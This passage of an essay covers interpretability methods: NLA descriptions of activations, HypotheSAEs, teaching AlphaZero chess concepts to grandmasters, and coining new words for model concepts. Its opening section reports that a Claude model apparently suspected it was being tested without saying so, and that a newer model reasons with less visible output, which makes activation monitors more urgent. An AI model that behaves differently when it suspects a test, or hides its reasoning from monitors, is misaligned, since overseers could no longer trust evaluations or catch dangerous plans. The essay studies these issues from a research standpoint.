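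Independent checks are more convincing. For the couplet, the researchers edited the NLA's description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse, "habit" with "house" and the carrots with cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. When they added enough of it, the model stopped rhyming on "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The change worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, but the result shows that the description captured something that affects what the model writes.

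Claims about what a model believes are the hardest to check, because nobody can look up the right answer. NLA descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, though it never said so, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made test questions more realistic, and it rose when they strengthened a direction representing being tested. The measure therefore seems to track something real, even if 26% is not an accurate estimate of how often the model had the suspicion.

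NLA descriptions also take more work to check than SAE labels. An SAE feature keeps its label, so people can test the label once and use it many times. An NLA writes a new description for every activation, and checking a sample of earlier descriptions shows only how often such descriptions are right, not whether a particular new one is. NLAs also need a lot of compute. Training one for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 powerful graphics processors, and using one on a whole transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. In May 2026, Anthropic considered NLAs too computationally demanding for large-scale monitoring of a model during training.

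However, the need to inspect activations is growing. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can catch less by reading its output. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that look at activations directly. An NLA that needed less compute could help with this even if it still invented details. A monitor that raises false alarms can still be useful if someone investigates them, but a description that leaves out a dangerous plan gives no sign that anything is missing.

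## Concepts for which people have no word

Describing a network in ordinary language works only for concepts that people can express. When researchers can't say what a network has found, there are three possible reasons. People may have the concept but not have connected it with the data, as when they know what surprise is but haven't noticed it in headlines that attract clicks. They may lack the concept but be able to learn it, as a chess player learns a new kind of plan from a coach. Or the concept may be too complicated for anyone to grasp.

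### A test for telling them apart

One way to tell which reason applies is to find out what it takes for people to predict new examples:

1. Give people a short description in ordinary words. If they then predict new examples well, they already had the concept.
2. If they don't, teach them with worked examples, and compare them with people who spent the same time practising alone. If the taught group does better on new examples, people can learn the concept.
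3. If no teaching helps, the concept may be out of reach. This is never certain, because a better teacher might succeed.

The answer depends on who takes the test. "Bone spurs" is a familiar concept to a doctor and a new one to most patients.

For the second step, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, measure the effect of teaching as

E = (average score of people who studied the machine's explanations) − (average score of people who studied examples alone)

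If people score 50% by guessing, 60% after practice alone and 75% after teaching, E is 15 points, not 25. The term "ultra-strong" comes from a ranking of learning systems. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains it, a weak learner improves its own predictions, a strong one also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, and an ultra-strong one measurably improves people's performance.

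### Familiar concepts in unfamiliar places

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, built a tool called HypotheSAEs that looks for familiar concepts that predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline. This is the kind of discovery that Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for. The tool works in three steps:

1. Turn each text into a vector of 1,536 numbers with an existing model, and train an SAE on the vectors. About a thousand features are enough, because the texts cover a narrow subject.
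2. Fit a linear model that predicts the outcome from the features, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. Adjust the penalty until the desired number of features is left, say 20.
3. Label these features automatically, by having GPT-4o compare ten texts where each is strongly active with ten where it is weakly active. Keep whichever of three descriptions best separates other strong and weak texts.

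Each description is then a hypothesis. To test it, a cheaper language model marks which unseen texts fit the description, and a statistical test shows whether the marks predict the outcome.

Movva and colleagues prove that a good description of a predictive feature must itself be predictive. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without something. Then

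|S(description) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − *m*) / *q*

where *m* is the lower of two proportions: how many texts that fit the description activate the feature, and how many texts that activate the feature fit the description. *q* is the share of texts that don't fit the description or the share that don't activate the feature, whichever is smaller. If *m* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.9, the two differences can be up to 0.22 apart. That is more than all but one of the effects the team found in headlines, so the theorem often guarantees nothing in practice, and the test on unseen texts matters more.

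The team generated 20 hypotheses for each of three collections: pairs of headlines for the same article, restaurant reviews, and speeches in the US Congress. Of the 60 hypotheses, 45 held up on unseen texts, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. Besides the link between surprise and clicks, the team found that headlines with a question for the reader got fewer clicks. Analysing the speeches cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes.

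Some of these findings were new, although researchers had studied the same data closely. An earlier study of Congress had listed 300 phrases typical of one party or the other. Given one speech from each party, a model using only those phrases matched the speeches to the right parties 61% of the time. Adding 33 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised this to 74%. The hypotheses were also easier to interpret. For example, the old list included "oil companies" as a Democratic phrase, while the new hypothesis was that Democrats criticise oil companies.

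Some hypotheses hold up but aren't interesting. The strongest sign of a Republican speech was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", presumably because Republicans had the majority and ran the proceedings. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) points out that the second step works with any statistical model, so researchers can use one that controls for such background differences. But they have to know which differences to control for.

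With HypotheSAEs, people don't have to choose, give examples of or name the concepts. But by design, it can report only concepts that GPT-4o can describe in a phrase. If a feature predicts clicks but every description of it is poor, it may represent a concept that people lack.

### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays better than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

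AlphaZero chooses its moves by using a neural network to guide a search through possible continuations. The team compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected. Write *z*ₜ⁺ for the network's activation after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*ₜ⁻ for its activation at the same point in a rejected line. The concept vector *v* is the one with the smallest total of absolute values for which

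*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

or the reverse, if the plan is to avoid something. (A vector of zeros satisfies this as written, so the preferred line has to win by some margin.) Suppose the preferred line gives the activations (2, 3) and (2, 5), and the rejected line gives (2, 1) and (3, 2). The second number is higher for the preferred line both times and the first is not, so *v* points along the second number. Nobody has to label any positions, because AlphaZero's own search determines which line is better.

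To find advanced concepts, the team used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. It then applied two filters.

The first stage tested each concept's teachability. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The team trained the pupil on some of these positions and tested it on the others. If the concept was useful, this training should help the pupil more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

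The second filter tested for novelty. The team tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and again from the main directions in grandmasters' games. It kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error no matter how many were used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 in every 1,000 passed both filters. The filter measures what grandmasters seldom play, which may include ideas they know.

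Each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
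| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice possible. Grandmasters described AlphaZero's ideas as "something new" and "not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind this puzzle only roughly, and concede that it isn't obvious what the concept's puzzles have in common. Even so, the grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

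The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, so the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.32. The gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of seven. The gain is still unlikely to be due to chance, although four people are a very small sample.

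A bigger problem is that the study had no control group for the human players. The grandmasters may have just learned to look for strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, though they think such experienced players are less prone to this. Showing some players solutions for unrelated concepts would have tested this possibility, and the study did use a control of this kind for the machine pupil. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that top players can learn something from AlphaZero's solutions, but weak evidence that they learned these particular concepts.

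Go provides evidence on a larger scale. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research showing that human players improved after superhuman programs appeared, partly by abandoning traditional strategies. But that research doesn't tie the improvement to any one concept.

### New words

The grandmasters learned the concepts without names, but they would need names to discuss them with one another. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should coin words for networks' concepts. They accept that it may always be possible to describe a concept at length in existing words, but think this would be too cumbersome. Without the word "house", we would have to describe one every time, and we couldn't form "houseboat". A new word also discourages people from assuming that a network's concept matches a human one. If researchers call a neuron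 "sentiment", they may forget that what it detects could differ from what people mean by sentiment.

One objection is that networks' concepts will come to match ours as networks improve. The evidence for this is mixed. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) provide some support for their view in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. In a network that plays at grandmaster level, they could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers might still contain the same concepts in a form that is harder to detect.

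Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way to teach a language model a new word:

1. Add the word to the model's vocabulary, with a vector like those of other words.
2. Collect questions that end "Give me a [new word] answer", each with one answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
3. Adjust only the new word's vector until the model prefers the answers that show the concept. The rest of the model stays the same.
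4. Ask the model what the word means.

To check the model's explanation, the team put it into the prompt in place of the word. They measured how far this moved the model from its usual answers (0%) to the training examples (100%):

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
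| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A stronger model wrote the long descriptions by summarising the first model's replies to a questionnaire. The descriptions worked impressively well, given that training never included a description of the concept.

A description that works on a model can still mislead a person. In an early experiment, a model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the model's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and also shortened another model's replies. Few people would guess that "lack" means "brief". The team calls such words machine-only synonyms.

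People had already chosen nearly all of these concepts, so the experiments mostly test communication rather than discovery. The closest they came to an unnamed concept was answers to which a stronger model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. The new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained examples instead. The team didn't test whether people could learn to recognise such answers.

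Later work has had mixed results. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) taught a model one word for short answers and another for answers suitable for children. The first worked about as well as a plain instruction, but the second worked less well (69%, against 86% for the instruction). Using both words together reduced the effect on child-friendliness to 23%, which is discouraging if new words are meant to be combined. When asked to explain the children's word, the model sometimes invented other words, such as "poornessily". *Concept Tokens* (2026) learns a new word's vector from many definitions of a concept, so people must already be able to define the concept.

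### Concepts that may be too complex

Some concepts are too complicated to learn. Thirty yes-or-no properties distinguish about a billion kinds of thing, and most ways of dividing these into two groups can't be described by a rule much shorter than a complete list, which would take 34 years to read at one entry a second.

It is less clear that any such concept is useful. A network that learns from a limited number of examples can't learn an arbitrary list of a billion entries, so whatever it uses must have some pattern. But the pattern could consist of thousands of weak clues that no person could notice or weigh. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim give the example of prompts in which changing one meaningless word drastically changes a model's response, an effect nobody yet knows how to reason about.

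The usual reply is that people can learn a complicated concept in parts. Ai and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a sequence of explanations helped people rediscover merge sort, a method that splits a list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results. Some concepts that seem too difficult are easy with the right procedure. For example, people can work out whether an even number of 30 properties are present by counting them, even though they can't see it at a glance.

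This reply works when the parts combine in a simple way. But if a concept is a weighted sum of 5,000 clues, a person could understand each clue and the idea of adding them up but still be unable to predict the total without a computer. Teaching only the 20 most important clues might be enough for a person to follow most of a network's decisions, but it would leave out clues that matter only in rare cases.

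### Whether teaching can replace a label

People who can apply a concept to new examples understand it well enough to predict what a network will do, even if the concept has no name. Teaching people the concept and testing them on new examples can therefore replace checking whether a label is good. Labels also let people search for a concept or mention it to someone else. Teaching can't do this, but an invented word with a set of examples could.

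Teaching is also slow. A label takes seconds to read, while testing 13 concepts in the AlphaZero study took four champions a lot of time, and the next player would have to learn the concepts from scratch. Success also does not prove that the pupil has learned the intended concept, since many concepts fit any set of examples. Someone who had learned only to distrust natural moves might solve some of the puzzles.

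Testing explanations with machines costs less than testing them on people, but it clearly failed in a case studied by Ai and colleagues. The task was to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative test. With eight possible locations, a test that separates four from four provides 1 bit of information, while one that separates one from seven provides only 0.54 bits. A program learned the strategy as explicit rules, language models turned the rules into explanations, and other language models graded them. In separate comparisons, the graders preferred explanations produced this way to hand-crafted ones that had successfully taught people in earlier studies.

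But people who read the generated explanations did no better than people who learned alone. Short explanations by experts helped only people who started out relatively strong. The results are exploratory, but the generated explanations were likely too complicated for the task. The graders were told to consider depth and level of detail, which may be the wrong things to reward in a lesson.

A machine pupil is a better substitute than a machine grader because it has to use what it has learned. But it may learn things that people can't, as "lack" illustrates. AlphaZero's pupil was an earlier version of the same network, so it probably learned the concepts much more easily than a person would. All 13 concepts taught to the grandmasters had passed the machine pupil's test, and the grandmasters improved on eight. Schut and colleagues didn't try to teach them any of the rejected concepts, so we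 don't know whether the pupil's results predict what people can learn. Teaching people a random sample of accepted and rejected concepts would show how far to rely on the pupil's results for the rest.
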